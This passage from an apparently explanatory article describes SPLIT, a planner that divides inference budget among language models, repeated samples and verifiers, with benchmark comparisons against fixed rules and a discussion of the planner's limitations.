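We can derive this by giving each sample a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and returning the first accepted one, which is the same as picking an accepted sample at random. A correct, accepted sample that arrives at time u is returned if no other accepted sample has arrived by then. Each other sample from model 1 has probability 1 − s₁u of not having arrived and been accepted by time u. Swapping the two models gives model 2's share, and adding the two models' shares gives the chance of a right answer.

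The correlation between models' failures matters a good deal when choosing which models to mix. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same competition problems. If their failures had been independent, mixing them would have added about 5 points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

Iyengar tested the planner on existing samples and verdicts from mathematics, science, programming and software-agent benchmarks. SPLIT planned on half the questions and answered the other half. The table shows each method's largest average loss, in percentage points below the best plan in hindsight.

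| Method | Largest loss | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | 12.7 | MATH |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 20.7 | MATH |
| Equal use of every model | 16.7 | MATH |
| Fixed formula for samples and checks | 11.95 | MATH |
| One judge call per solution | 2.6 | GPQA |
| Nine judge calls per solution | 3.8 | GPQA |
| Fixed passing score of 0.5 | 2.6 | SWE-bench Verified |
| No verifier | 3.6 | SWE-bench Verified |
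| SPLIT, with a suitable verifier model | 0.8 | CodeContests |

Across all the tests, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one test. On SWE-bench Verified, SPLIT used no verifier when the budget allowed only one attempt, a lenient verifier threshold with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

The largest losses, which come from MATH with a simulated verifier, overstate the case against simple rules. At small budgets, always using the strongest model returned nothing because even one run exceeded the budget. With a budget of four, SPLIT drew three samples from a smaller model and got 36% of the problems right. In practice, a developer would use the strongest model that fit the budget. On CodeContests, which used real programming tests, always using the strongest model lost 0.94 points and SPLIT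 lost 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only needs to rank the plans. It picks a plan whose predicted success is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, so the chosen plan can fall short of the best by no more than the difference between their forecast errors (predicted minus actual success). If every prediction is five points too high, the errors cancel. On MATH, the largest forecast error averaged 11 points, but the chosen plans fell only 0.5 points short of the best.

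The system can also stop working on a question as soon as the verifier accepts an answer. On CodeContests, this saved 5% to 25% of the compute and left success almost unchanged. When the system could also use the saved compute on unsolved problems and choose which model to try next, success was 0.56 points higher than under the fixed plan.

### Where the planner loses

SPLIT's advantage depends on each model's price per token. If the price is the same for every model, always using the strongest model beats SPLIT by about half a point on CodeContests. The fixed formula for samples and checks, which Iyengar adapted from work by Singhi and colleagues, was also very slightly better than SPLIT in two of the tests.

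How SPLIT models the verifier's accuracy matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the verifier was equally accurate on every issue lost 2.4 points. A version that let accuracy vary lost 0.3 points, and choosing between the two automatically lost 0.6. The last figure is the fairest guide for a developer who doesn't know in advance which version suits her task.

SPLIT predicted coverage slightly less accurately than a simple curve fitted to the pilot, with an average error of 3.3 points compared with 2.6. When the system picked the highest-scoring patch, SPLIT's error was 3.3 points and the curve's was 1.6. When the pilot was small and drawn from older software agents, every method badly underestimated newer agents. SPLIT's formula also assumes that samples for the same question are independent, so near-identical answers could make its predictions inaccurate.

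The planner's objective is a more serious limitation for factual work. SPLIT maximises the share of right answers and treats a withheld answer as no better than a wrong one, which is equivalent to setting L to zero. In the six-call example with questions that the model always gets wrong, it would choose the vote even if a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right answer did good. The developer can fix this fairly easily by ranking plans by net score instead, since the fitted quantities also predict the share of wrong answers. Nobody has yet tested that version, and none of Iyengar's benchmarks measures recall of obscure facts.

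The pilot also uses part of the budget. With 250 questions and 32 samples each, it takes 8,000 samples from every model tested, plus labels and verifier calls. Answering 1,000 questions at six calls each takes only 6,000 calls, so a smaller pilot that compares two or three plans makes more sense for a job of that size. For a million questions, the 8,000 samples would be about 0.1% of the total.
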